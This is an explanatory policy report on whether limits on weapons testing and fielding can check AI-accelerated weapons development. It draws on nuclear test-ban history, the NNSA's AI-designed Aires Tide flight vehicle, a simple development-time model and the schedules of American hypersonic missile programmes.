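# Limits on testing and fielding as a check on AI-accelerated weapons development

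## What does it mean to restrict testing rather than design?

A test limit is an agreement or pledge that bans, caps or sets a threshold on tests of a weapon but leaves research and design unrestricted. Governments have applied such limits mainly to nuclear explosions, and have also proposed or adopted them for missiles and missile defences. They limit tests because tests are easier for other governments to detect than design work. People design weapons in offices and laboratories and on computers, where a foreign government sees very little. But a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, a missile launch leaves a hot plume, and most deployments put equipment and troops where satellites can photograph them.

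AI matters to this choice because it speeds up the part of the work that outsiders cannot see. It has already designed a test vehicle, Aires Tide. In AI-compressed development, AI does part of the design, analysis or production, so those steps take much less time, and rivals who watch for signs of a long research effort may get little warning. If weapons must still go through visible testing and fielding, a limit on those steps might hold where nobody could enforce a limit on research.

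### From research to fielding

A new long-range missile, for example, begins as research on propellants, guidance and heat shields. Outsiders can read the published papers and budget lines, but much of this research also serves space launch, so they can infer little about intentions from it. In the design stage, engineers use computers to settle the missile's size, range and accuracy, and outsiders can't see this work without espionage. The prototype stage leaves the first physical traces, because workers build an engine and fire it on a fixed stand that a satellite can photograph.

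The prototype then flies in a field test. Infrared satellites detect the exhaust, radars track the trajectory, and the testing state usually warns ships and aircraft away from the area where the missile will land. The missile also transmits telemetry, the performance data that its own engineers need and that foreign receivers can often intercept. Production moves back indoors, where satellite images can show the factory and perhaps the canisters that leave it, but not what the workers are assembling. Fielding means putting the weapon into service with armed forces, including deploying it and training units. The missile then becomes easier to observe again, because fielding involves silos or garages, crew exercises and practice launches.

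A weapons program is most visible at the field test, less visible during production, and more visible again when the weapon is fielded. This is why a development-stage limit, one that takes effect between laboratory research and deployment, usually begins at the first field test. American negotiators read the word "development" in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in roughly that way. This visibility also lets states do much of the monitoring with national technical means, their own satellites, radars and seismometers, without entering the other side's territory.

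A missile is an easier case than targeting software, which can pass through every one of these stages inside a building. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, points out that many new military technologies cannot be counted, that on-site inspection does not apply to them and that monitoring them by national technical means is practically impossible. She sees the best prospects for binding treaties in hypersonic weapons and missile defences, which are both large hardware. For AI and cyber capabilities, she recommends informal commitments about how states use them and argues against trying to limit their development at all.

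### What kind of limit it is

Arms control can be quantitative, limiting how many weapons a state has, or qualitative, limiting what kinds of weapons exist or how good they become. An article from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, gives New START as an example of a quantitative limit. That treaty capped American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026. The article counts limits on explosive testing as qualitative, because tests verify a weapon's performance, reliability, safety and yield. A state under a cap may still replace every old warhead with a better one, while a state under a test ban may still build as many copies as it likes of a warhead it has already tested.

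Test limits come in four forms. A full ban forbids every test of a given kind. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would ban all nuclear explosions. A partial ban forbids tests only in certain places, as the treaty of 1963 did by banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A threshold permits tests below some level. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited explosive yield to 150 kilotons, and a missile agreement might limit range or speed. Thresholds are harder to monitor than bans because the other side must measure each test as well as detect it. A quota permits a fixed number of tests, such as six missile flights a year. It rules out no design, but engineers must choose which designs to test, and commanders must wait longer to learn how reliable a weapon is.

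A moratorium is a declared pause in testing, usually voluntary and without inspection. It binds a state more loosely than other test limits, since it may cover all tests or only some. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the nuclear moratorium of 1958–1961 as a partial success that then failed. It began alongside talks on a permanent ban, which ran into trouble at once. According to a United Nations history, the Soviet Union wanted the three nuclear powers to stop testing and then work out the controls, while the Western powers wanted to agree on the controls first. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a series of some 50 explosions. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported early in 1962 that President Kennedy, in response, now also wanted inspection against preparations for tests, in addition to monitors that would detect the tests themselves. Such inspection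 would have covered the hidden stages before a test, which a test limit is supposed to leave alone.

A moratorium can also fail when other states do not join it. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and extended the pause through 1986, but the Reagan administration did not join him. Pressure from the Soviet military then forced him to let testing resume, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019).

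### The argument and its premises

The case for limiting tests rests on a short causal argument.

1. Armed forces will not rely on a weapon of a new kind until someone has tested it.
2. Other states can see the test.
3. A state that sees a forbidden test has time to respond before the tester has a usable force.

If these premises hold, a ban on tests keeps new weapons out of service without anyone having to police what scientists think or calculate. Supporters often leave the premise about time unstated, but if it is false, other countries would detect a test too late to respond.

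Good early evidence that new weapons need tests comes from the General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientists who advised the United States Atomic Energy Commission. They were considering the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an ordinary fission bomb would ignite a much larger fusion reaction. Developing it would require tritium production, more theoretical study, the engineering of promising designs, and instrumented tests. The committee saw no experiment short of an actual test that would add much to confidence in a given model. Theory would help but could not settle whether a model would work, and arriving at a workable one might take many tests. These scientists opposed the bomb, so they were not defending a test programme. The committee's later letter to Lewis Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, is weaker evidence because it is a plea for the test programme, but it does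 show what the laboratories used tests for. In it, the committee warned that without tests the laboratories could not prove out their advances in the size, efficiency and variety of weapons.

The rule has exceptions. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever testing the design in a full explosion, because its mechanism was simple and its designers trusted it. The need for a test depends on how much doubt remains after the calculations, and AI might weaken the case for restricting testing most by reducing that doubt. If simulations become good enough, or if commanders merely believe they are, an untested weapon could enter service. AI could also speed up manufacturing, which would leave less time to respond between a successful test and a usable force. AI does much less to hide a large explosion or a long missile flight.

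Whether outsiders can detect a test depends on its size and where it happens. American instruments picked up the first Soviet atomic explosion in 1949 from outside Soviet territory. By 1958, detection had become harder. According to a technical finding from that year in the State Department's published records, a practical system could detect and identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except for some small underground ones. But the system would need about 70 stations on Soviet and Chinese soil, mobile teams with immediate access to suspicious sites, and rights to fly over parts of both countries on certain occasions.

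### The pledge of 1949

The idea of verifying a weapons ban by detecting tests rather than by inspection goes back to the General Advisory Committee's meeting of 29 and 30 October 1949, five weeks after President Truman announced the Soviet atomic explosion. All eight members present hoped that the world could avoid the hydrogen bomb, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce it. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join the pledge. They wrote that even "without control machinery", another power's progress towards a test would very probably be detectable by physical means, and that the American stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate against a violator. Fermi said he had wanted to "outlaw the thing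 before it was born" when he testified at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, the transcript of which is published in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Polenberg (2002).

Fermi and Rabi asked nations to renounce developing and building the bomb. Testing mattered in their proposal only because a test would reveal a violation, so it was not yet strictly a test limit. In The New York Review of Books in 1982, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described an agreement that would have banned only thermonuclear explosions large enough to detect from abroad and left theoretical work free. He acknowledged that he had filled in the details with hindsight, and he thought that one more discussion in 1949 might have resolved the difference between the two versions.

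That discussion never took place, and the documents of the time suggest why. The pledge takes up a few sentences at the end of an annex, which the committee attached to its report but did not make part of it. Fermi and Rabi did not say which experiments would violate the pledge or what research could continue. The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) asked Truman whether the United States should now develop the bomb, a yes-or-no question that made it hard to include an offer to Moscow.

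According to Bundy's history, secrecy kept the debate to a handful of people, nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and the staff who prepared the decision never studied the idea. Oppenheimer understood it, but he warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less binding than the American proposal of 1946 for an international atomic authority would stir up too much argument to win approval in time. Truman settled the matter on 31 January 1950 in a seven-minute meeting. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and concluded that he had no choice. That was a reason to reject the promise that six members wanted regardless of Soviet conduct, but not a reason to reject a mutual pledge, which nobody had put in front of him. Neither government ever raised an alternative with the other, so it is unknown how Stalin would have responded.

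### The postponement of 1952

By the spring of 1952, American scientists had a promising design for a hydrogen bomb and a test date in November. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, saw that a ban could keep the weapon from existing only if it came before the first explosion. He and Oppenheimer sat on a panel that advised the State Department on disarmament. According to the department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. The United States would then learn, without sending inspectors, whether the Soviet Union kept its word. Bush stressed that this was an illustration, not a firm proposal.

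John Ferguson of the department's policy planning staff objected at once. The United States had been telling the world that disclosure and verification must come first in any disarmament plan. The idea was practical because it needed no inspectors, but for the same reason it would suggest that disclosure and verification were not essential. Paul Nitze, from the same staff, raised the wider problem that he saw no chance of putting any verification procedure into effect without an armistice in Korea.

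The panel's own witnesses also disagreed, according to the minutes of its June meeting, which Bundy, then its secretary, enclosed with his *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952). An expert on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay larger weapons, since Moscow would pursue them in any case. A scientific adviser thought that American success would spur a Soviet programme that might not otherwise go ahead. Bundy told Dulles that the August meetings would essentially start from scratch, which left the panel only weeks before the test. Meanwhile, the Defense Department was pressing to intensify the thermonuclear programme. Its acting secretary, Foster, wrote in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that recent developments were so significant that the government should re-evaluate its effort.

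The panel went on to propose postponing the test, and Bush took the case as high as Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson would not try to stop a project with so much technical success and political support. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the explosion for the sake of an agreement. The United States detonated the device on 1 November 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons.

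The physicist Herbert York compared the American and Soviet programmes and concluded that the United States could have waited for a Soviet thermonuclear test and still matched the Soviet weapons in time. The American device weighed some 80 tons, far too much for any bomber, and planners expected usable weapons to take about another 18 months. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* confirms from data on Soviet tests that the first Soviet thermonuclear device, of August 1953, was not a superbomb and had a much lower yield. Bundy accepted York's conclusion as a technical judgment but not as a political one, because he thought no president could have held back alone and then escaped blame for an apparent Soviet breakthrough. A mutual ban would have eased this difficulty, but a president would still have had to defend the lost time if Moscow broke its word.

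The American Joint Chiefs of Staff stressed that risk when the government considered a pause two years later. Their *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954) argued that Soviet theorists would use the pause to approach the American level. Moscow could then break the agreement and run proof tests of what its theorists had worked out, which arms controllers call breakout. The chiefs treated Soviet bad faith as certain, which they could not know, but their argument requires only that it was possible. On their argument, the freedom to design is both the chief attraction of a test limit and its main danger. Faster design would increase that danger, since a state could come out of even a short pause with many finished designs ready for a first test.

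## If AI shortens design, how much time does testing still take?

How much AI adds to the danger the Joint Chiefs described depends on how much it speeds up design and how long testing takes afterwards. Governments keep most evidence on the speed of weapons design secret. The best public example is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the American nuclear weapons laboratories designed with AI. Their parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), announced it on 24 June 2026.

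### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is a cone-shaped instrument, 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall, that carries sensors through the atmosphere to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. It is not a weapon. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, made it with the Kansas City National Security Campus, a plant that produces non-nuclear warhead parts. NNSA (2026) presented it as the first result of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to link the laboratories' supercomputers with AI tools. Work on Aires Tide had already begun when President Trump launched that programme on 24 November 2025.

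According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, engineers used AI to lay out the inside of the vehicle, including its sensors and power lines, and to help the structure withstand heat and stress. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, project leader Daniel Turner said his team connected an AI model to the simulation programs that engineers already used. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat, and the AI would run the simulations, compare the results and offer a choice of designs. Engineers had previously set up each run by hand, so by Turner's account the AI saved them labour without changing the physics in the simulations.

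Two of the agency's largest computers, Venado at Los Alamos and El Capitan at Livermore, did much of the calculation. Venado is a machine for AI work, and El Capitan modelled heat flow and vibration. According to Aerospace Testing International, El Capitan ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, at 1.742 billion billion operations a second. A metal printer then made the fuselage from Inconel, a heat-resistant nickel alloy, printing seven nested pieces together in less than six days.

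Sandia says the work ran from October 2025 to March 2026. On 19 May a team released a half-scale version from a balloon over Dugway Proving Ground, an army range in Utah. The NNSA reports two successful flight tests that month, both from 32,000 feet. Both vehicles were smaller versions, according to SIGNAL Media, and the researchers recovered one.

The NNSA claims that the product was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. Sandia's own dates give a smaller speedup of nearly five times. Its researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, and it says this normally takes about two years. If the time until the drops in May is included, the speedup falls to about three times. The NNSA may have been timing manufacture alone, but it published no breakdown.

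In the Aires Tide demonstration, according to the agency that ran it, a team with AI, very large computers and a metal printer took a vehicle of this kind from nothing to flight in under eight months. This shows that such a pace is possible, but it doesn't establish a typical speed-up, because nobody built the same vehicle the old way for comparison. AI's share of the time saved is also hard to separate from the effects of the printer and the priority given to a showcase project. The drops reproduced little of what a warhead endures. Even without air resistance, an object that falls from 32,000 feet reaches only about 440 metres a second, while the warhead of an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at about 7 kilometres a second. Sandia made Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator, not for production, so nobody had to certify it for service or build it in numbers.

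Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, expects much more from the method. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, he wrote in September that his agency wants to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those it already plans, and soon enough to affect adversaries' decisions. He conceded that thermonuclear warheads take years to develop and that no single technology will change that, but he argued that rivals will see less point in introducing novel nuclear weapons if the United States can field tailored ones quickly. He described the contest with Russia and China as a "capabilities race" rather than an arms race, but qualitative arms control tries to slow capabilities races. Williams offered no evidence that rivals would be discouraged, and they could just as well speed up their own design work.

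### A model of development time

A faster design stage saves only as much time as design used to take. A simple model shows how much that leaves:

time = D/s + N/r

D is the design time in years without AI, s is the factor by which AI speeds it up, N is the number of tests the armed forces require before accepting the weapon, and r is the number of tests a year. The numbers in the table are hypothetical.

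| Case | D | s | N | r | Design (years) | Testing (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no quota | 4 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| AI speeds up design | 4 | 7 | 20 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a quota of two tests a year | 4 | 7 | 20 | 2 | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| The same quota, and AI also cuts the tests required | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 |

A sevenfold speed-up in design does not quite halve the total time, because the tests still take four years. Even instant design would leave those four years. For the same reason, whether the true speed-up for Aires Tide is sevenfold or fivefold makes little difference. Using 4.8 instead of seven in the model adds about three months to the total.

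A quota of two tests a year adds six years to the programme with or without AI, because the delay depends only on the number of tests and the two testing rates. Without AI, the programme grows from 8 to 14 years, an increase of 75 per cent. With AI, its length more than doubles, to over ten years. Since AI has already cut design to 0.6 years, further progress in design can save at most seven months of that total.

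A quota could fail if AI also cuts the tests required from 20 to six, as in the last row. The quota then adds only 1.8 years, and the weapon is ready in less than half the time that the old programme took with no quota. Even with as many as 14 tests, the AI-assisted programme under the quota finishes sooner than the old one did without it. A quota therefore delays a programme more as design speeds up and less as engineers need fewer tests, so a government negotiating one should worry more about N than about s. A complete ban, in which r is zero, stops any weapon that needs even one test but has no effect on a weapon that needs none.

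### What real programmes add

The model has separate, consecutive stages for design and testing, includes design only once, and ends before production. American hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight, show how much the model omits.

Design and testing are also hard to separate. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, finds that major American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO traces much of the delay to immature technology. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the Pentagon's five-year fast track with technologies that still needed work. Engineers mature a technology by calculating, building and testing in turn, so AI can speed up only part of the cycle. A weapon that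 uses proven parts can be developed much faster. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances standoff cruise missile program with live-fire test* (January 2026) reports that ERAM, a simpler cruise missile, flew with a live warhead less than 16 months after the first contract.

The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, or HACM, had the opposite trouble because its contractor, Raytheon, finished the design late. The five-year limit then left time for only five flight tests instead of the planned seven. Officials told GAO in 2025 that five would still give them enough confidence to declare the missile operational, the defence news site DefenseScoop reported. A year later the schedule had "effectively zero margin", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). One serious failure would probably leave the programme unable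 to complete even five flights, and officials wanted to use results from at least the first three to decide whether to start buying the missile.

In this case slow design used up time for tests, so faster design might have restored the two lost flights. HACM also shows that N is partly a choice. The Air Force cut the number of tests from seven to five because time ran out, not because simulation had made the other two unnecessary. A government under a quota could lower its standards in the same way, with or without AI.

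The HACM programme also overlapped its stages. Engineers tested parts while they were still finishing the design, so they might have to redesign any that failed. The Air Force also planned to buy missiles before flights had demonstrated everything the weapon should do, according to DefenseScoop's account of the 2026 assessment. Overlap makes a programme shorter than the sum in the model if the tests go well.

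Flight testing of Dark Eagle, the Army's long-range hypersonic missile, took longer than planned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026). The Army planned three flight tests before fielding the first battery in fiscal year 2023. The booster failed in October 2021, the complete missile failed in June 2022, and in 2023 crews called off two attempts before launch. The first fully successful test was in June 2024, followed by others in December 2024 and March 2026. The Navy uses the same missile under the name Conventional Prompt Strike and launched it successfully in 2025, according to GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026).

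That makes six reported launches in about four and a half years. A quota of two a year would not have slowed this programme, because a quota only slows a programme that could otherwise test more often. The delay came from the two years between the second failure and the first success, when engineers had to find out what had gone wrong and fix it. AI could shorten some of that time, because after each failure engineers return to design work, which the model includes only once.

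The premise that armed forces wait for tests holds for Dark Eagle's first successful flight, but much less for the long series of tests that evaluators would like. The Army and Navy paused production until the missile had flown successfully, and the Army paused fielding too, but they did not wait for many successes. The Army activated its first battery in December 2025, at first without missiles, according to Sandboxx's *Military still faces delays in its hypersonic weapon programs*. The Pentagon's test office, in DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, had too little data to judge whether the system was effective, and expected to have enough only when operational tests ended in early 2027. DOT&E also lacked the data to assess the lethality of the Navy's version, partly because early flights had no realistic targets, and the last phase of testing will come after fiscal year 2030. The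 missiles for the Army's second battery include small changes that have not been tested in flight. For a weapon that a government wants badly, N may be closer to six than to 20 even without help from AI.

Production follows design and testing, and can take longer than either. Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven of the common missiles a year, about half the Navy's target of 12, according to a GAO study reported by DefenseScoop (2026). An Army battery can launch eight missiles at a time and will have eight spares, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency*. At the present rate, those 16 missiles would take about two and a half years to build. The Army's budget documents include a plan to buy 4,500 by fiscal year 2031, which would take more than 600 years at that rate. Liang points out that the plan's total cost is also inconsistent with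 the current price of about $39 million a missile, so either the Army expects much cheaper production or it will have to revise its figures.

Slow production gives other states longer to respond to a test. It also limits testing, because test missiles are built on the same production line as missiles for the troops. If printing and AI speed up missile production, as the NNSA says they did for Aires Tide, both effects will weaken.

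### Queues for tunnels and ranges

American engineers also wait months or years for wind tunnels and flight ranges, according to rebuilding.tech's *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*, a policy proposal from about 2025. Industry participants reported that nearly every suitable tunnel was booked at least a year ahead. The country had roughly 40 ground facilities fit for hypersonic work, many of them decades old, and fewer than six working arcjet tunnels, which blast heat shields with extremely hot gas. Preparing the safety analysis and instruments for a flight could itself take months. The proposal argues for more spending on test facilities, which is a reason to stress the shortage, but even so, its figure of barely more than one flight a quarter is low. It puts China's rate at 20 times the American one but doesn't specify which tests are included.

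A shortage of wind tunnels limits how many weapon designs can be tested, much as a negotiated quota would. AI would lengthen the queue at first, because faster designers would send more designs to the same tunnels.

The Pentagon is trying to remove the shortage of test flights with MACH-TB, a hypersonic test bed meant to take the country from about five flights a year to around 50, mostly on commercial vehicles. According to AVweb's *Pentagon Expands Hypersonic Testbed*, the programme now includes reusable vehicles from Stratolaunch and Varda Space Industries. Stratolaunch (2026) put its share at $90.8 million for several flights over two years. Its uncrewed Talon-A, which drops from a carrier aircraft, exceeded five times the speed of sound in December 2024 and March 2025. The Department of Defense called these the first American flights of a reusable hypersonic vehicle since the X-15 rocket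 plane retired in 1968.

Wall (2026), in *Double digits! Air-launched 'Talon A' hypersonic vehicle notches big flight milestone*, reported more than ten Talon-A flights by August 2026. That is a large change from one flight a quarter nationwide, though still far from 50 a year. In Europe, the start-up Hypersonica raised €100 million in private funding after the first flight of its missile demonstrator and plans to test faster, according to Aviation Week's *Hypersonica To Accelerate Testing Pace With Funding Boost*.

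If ten programmes shared 50 flights a year equally, each would get five, the rate in the first row of the table. But AI and cheap manufacture could raise the rate further. Aires Tide is an early example, since Sandia built it to make flight tests more frequent, and its engineers are considering whether to print vehicles at the test range. In the model, raising r from five to 20 cuts the AI-assisted programme from 4.6 years to 1.6. A quota of two flights a year would still hold it at 10.6 years, so the quota would add nine years, compared with six when r is five.

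This holds only if the quota covers flights of components as well as complete missiles. A test bed usually carries parts of a weapon, such as a heat shield or a sensor, and engineers who have already flown the parts may need fewer flights of the whole missile. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes how Sandia used a small research rocket to gather re-entry vibration data for a planned nuclear warhead, the W93. Engineers use the data to improve their models. According to Liang, the Navy and Air Force are studying how nuclear warhead components perform in a hypersonic test bed, with tests of a fuze to follow in fiscal year 2028. A quota that counted only complete missiles would exclude all of these flights, as well as a balloon drop in Utah. A state could then fly components dozens of times a year and save its two permitted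 missile tests for designs that it already had good reason to trust.

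## Did the nuclear test bans slow the development of warheads?

Governments have restricted nuclear explosions for longer than any other kind of weapons test, and outsiders can count most of the explosions. The 1963 treaty restricted where they could take place, the 1974 treaty limited their size, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans them altogether.

Designers tested largely to make warheads lighter. Ernest Graves was an Army general who headed the Atomic Energy Commission's military division in the early 1970s. He says in the US Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Ernest Graves* that with further testing, designers might get the same yield from half the weight, which would allow a smaller and cheaper missile.

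Most modern warheads save weight by using two stages. A small fission bomb, the primary, compresses and ignites a second stage, which releases most of the energy. The primary is usually "boosted" by a little hydrogen gas, which fuses inside it and releases neutrons that make the fission more complete. If the gas does not fuse properly, the primary may be too weak to ignite the second stage, and the warhead fails. Boosting is the step that designers most want to check with an explosive test.

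### 1963: testing moves underground

President Kennedy wanted a complete ban, but Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, according to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a paper from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the CTBT. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, explains that underground tests stayed legal unless they spread radioactive debris across a border. The National Security Archive (2003) attributes this compromise partly to pressure on both sides to keep testing, including a wish in Washington to test low-yield battlefield weapons.

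Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, compiled the counts below for SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

| Year | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground | All states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 | 71 |
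| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 60 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 | 58 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 76 |

Comparing later years with the 1962 peak makes the treaty look more effective than it was. The three original parties (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) conducted 474 tests in the eight years from 1955 to 1962, a period that includes the moratorium, and the same number in the eight years from 1964 to 1971.

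American tests rose from 251 in the earlier period to 338 in the later one, while Soviet tests fell from 203 to 133. The treaty may have slowed Soviet designers somewhat, because the Soviet Union had tested underground only twice, while the United States already knew how to do it. But Soviet designers had just finished 136 atmospheric tests in two years and may have had less left to try.

The treaty closed off some lines of work. The Soviet test of 1961, at about 50 megatons, was too large to repeat underground, where the largest American test, in 1971, was just under five megatons. The two sides also could no longer explode warheads high in the atmosphere to learn how they would affect radars and incoming missiles. But the military trend was towards small warheads, which could be tested underground. In the years after the treaty, American laboratories developed warheads compact enough for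 one missile to carry several. Even IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, accepts that the nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons. France and China stayed outside the treaty and conducted 69 more atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980.

### 1974: a cap on yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Graves, the limit first proposed was a third as high, and American officials got it raised because they did not want a treaty that restricted the United States without a tangible benefit. He also saw a need to speed up tests of larger weapons before the limit took effect. Any test limit with a known starting date gives laboratories a reason to hurry, and in this case they had nearly two years, from the signing in July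 1974 until the limit began on 31 March 1976.

FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* points out that the cap ended full-yield tests of the largest warheads, which both countries had tested often in the 1960s. It did not end the development of warheads above the limit. At the end of the 1980s, the United States introduced the W88, a submarine missile warhead with a published yield of more than 450 kilotons. Engineers could test the primary fully and the second stage at reduced yield, then calculate how the warhead would perform at full yield. The cap did not reduce the number of tests either. The two countries conducted 176 from 1972 to 1975 and 178 from 1977 to 1980. Yields were falling anyway, because more accurate missiles could destroy the same target with a smaller explosion.

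Critics attacked the treaty from both sides, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* recounts. Supporters of arms control thought 150 kilotons was far too high. Sceptics, including the foundation, feared that the cap would freeze a Soviet lead in high-yield warheads. They also warned that the methods of the time could sometimes measure a test at the limit as twice its real size. The treaty entered into force only after the two countries had measured each other's explosions in joint experiments. They ratified it on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, when the Cold War was nearly over.

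### 1996: no explosions of any size

The CTBT's preamble says that ending nuclear explosions will constrain the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons and stop work on new, more advanced kinds. But the treaty bans only the explosions, which was one of India's reasons for refusing to sign.

The treaty text does not define a nuclear explosion. Under the zero-yield reading, the treaty bans any explosion in which a fission chain reaction sustains itself. It therefore allows subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives may compress plutonium and some atoms may split, but each round of fission is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. In a hydronuclear test, the reaction sustains itself briefly, so the treaty forbids it, even though the reaction may release less energy than 100 kilograms of TNT and can release less than the chemical explosives do.

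American officials had argued over this boundary. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official who supports renewed testing, says the Defense Department favoured a limit of 500 tons in 1993. The weapons laboratories asked for a limit somewhat below one kiloton so that they could check whether a warhead's first stage worked. The Clinton administration chose a limit of zero in 1995.

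In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, assessed what tests at each level would allow. The Arms Control Association reproduces the assessment. For a state with long experience of testing, the main possibilities are these:

| Yield of the test | What the state could achieve |
|---|---|
| Subcritical only | Limited insight into boosted designs |
| Under 0.1 ton | Validation of an unboosted fission weapon of about 10 tons |
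| 0.1 to 10 tons | Validation of an unboosted fission weapon of about 100 tons |
| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Proof tests of compact weapons up to 1–2 kilotons, and partial development of primaries |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Full tests of some primaries and of low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 20 kilotons | Full tests of new boosted and thermonuclear designs |

A state with more nuclear testing experience gains little by raising its test yields from zero to a few tons, but at several hundred tons it can begin to study boosting. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) repeats an earlier finding that less experienced states would gain less. Low-yield or hidden tests might help them to prepare, but would not give them better weapons than they could field without testing.

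Sources disagree about whether all states accept zero yield. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) do. Schneider thinks Russia counts only releases of a ton or more as tests, and he cites American intelligence reports from 1999 in which Viktor Mikhaylov, a senior Russian nuclear official, defended hydronuclear experiments. In 2017 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, co-wrote an essay affirming that the treaty bans explosions "whatever the yield". The essay is more recent and more authoritative than the 1999 reports, but it does not establish what Russian laboratories do.

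### Who has tested since 1996

India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of them has signed the treaty. North Korea's tests support the premise that a newcomer needs explosions to develop advanced warheads. Fedchenko reports that the last test was about ten times as powerful as the one before, and that an American estimate put it at 140 kilotons. North Korea announced it as a hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile. Most commentators found that plausible, though analysts can use seismic waves to estimate the size of an explosion but not to identify the type of bomb.

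India has since kept to a moratorium on testing, which may have held back its arsenal. K. Santhanam, who helped direct the 1998 tests, said in 2009 that India's thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its planned yield and that the country needed more tests. Other senior Indian scientists rejected this. If Santhanam was right, India still has no proven hydrogen bomb 28 years after the tests.

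### What states have fielded without testing

Since 1996, the United States has only modified warheads that had already passed explosive tests. The B61-11 bomb of 1997 put an existing nuclear explosive in a hard case that can penetrate the ground. A new fuze made the W76-1 submarine warhead more effective against hardened targets.

The W76-2, a low-yield version of the W76-1 warhead, went to sea at the end of 2019, less than two years after the Trump administration called for it. Outside analysts put its yield at about five kilotons, compared with about 90 for the W76-1, and believe that engineers disabled the second stage so that only the primary explodes. The B61-13 bomb combines the high yield of an older model with the guided tail and safety features of a newer one. The Pentagon announced it in October 2023, and the NNSA finished the first one in May 2025.

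These weapons needed no nuclear tests, so the ban did not delay them, and they gave commanders new options in two years or less. States are also free to improve accuracy, fuzes and delivery systems, and these improvements can matter more to a war plan than a new primary.

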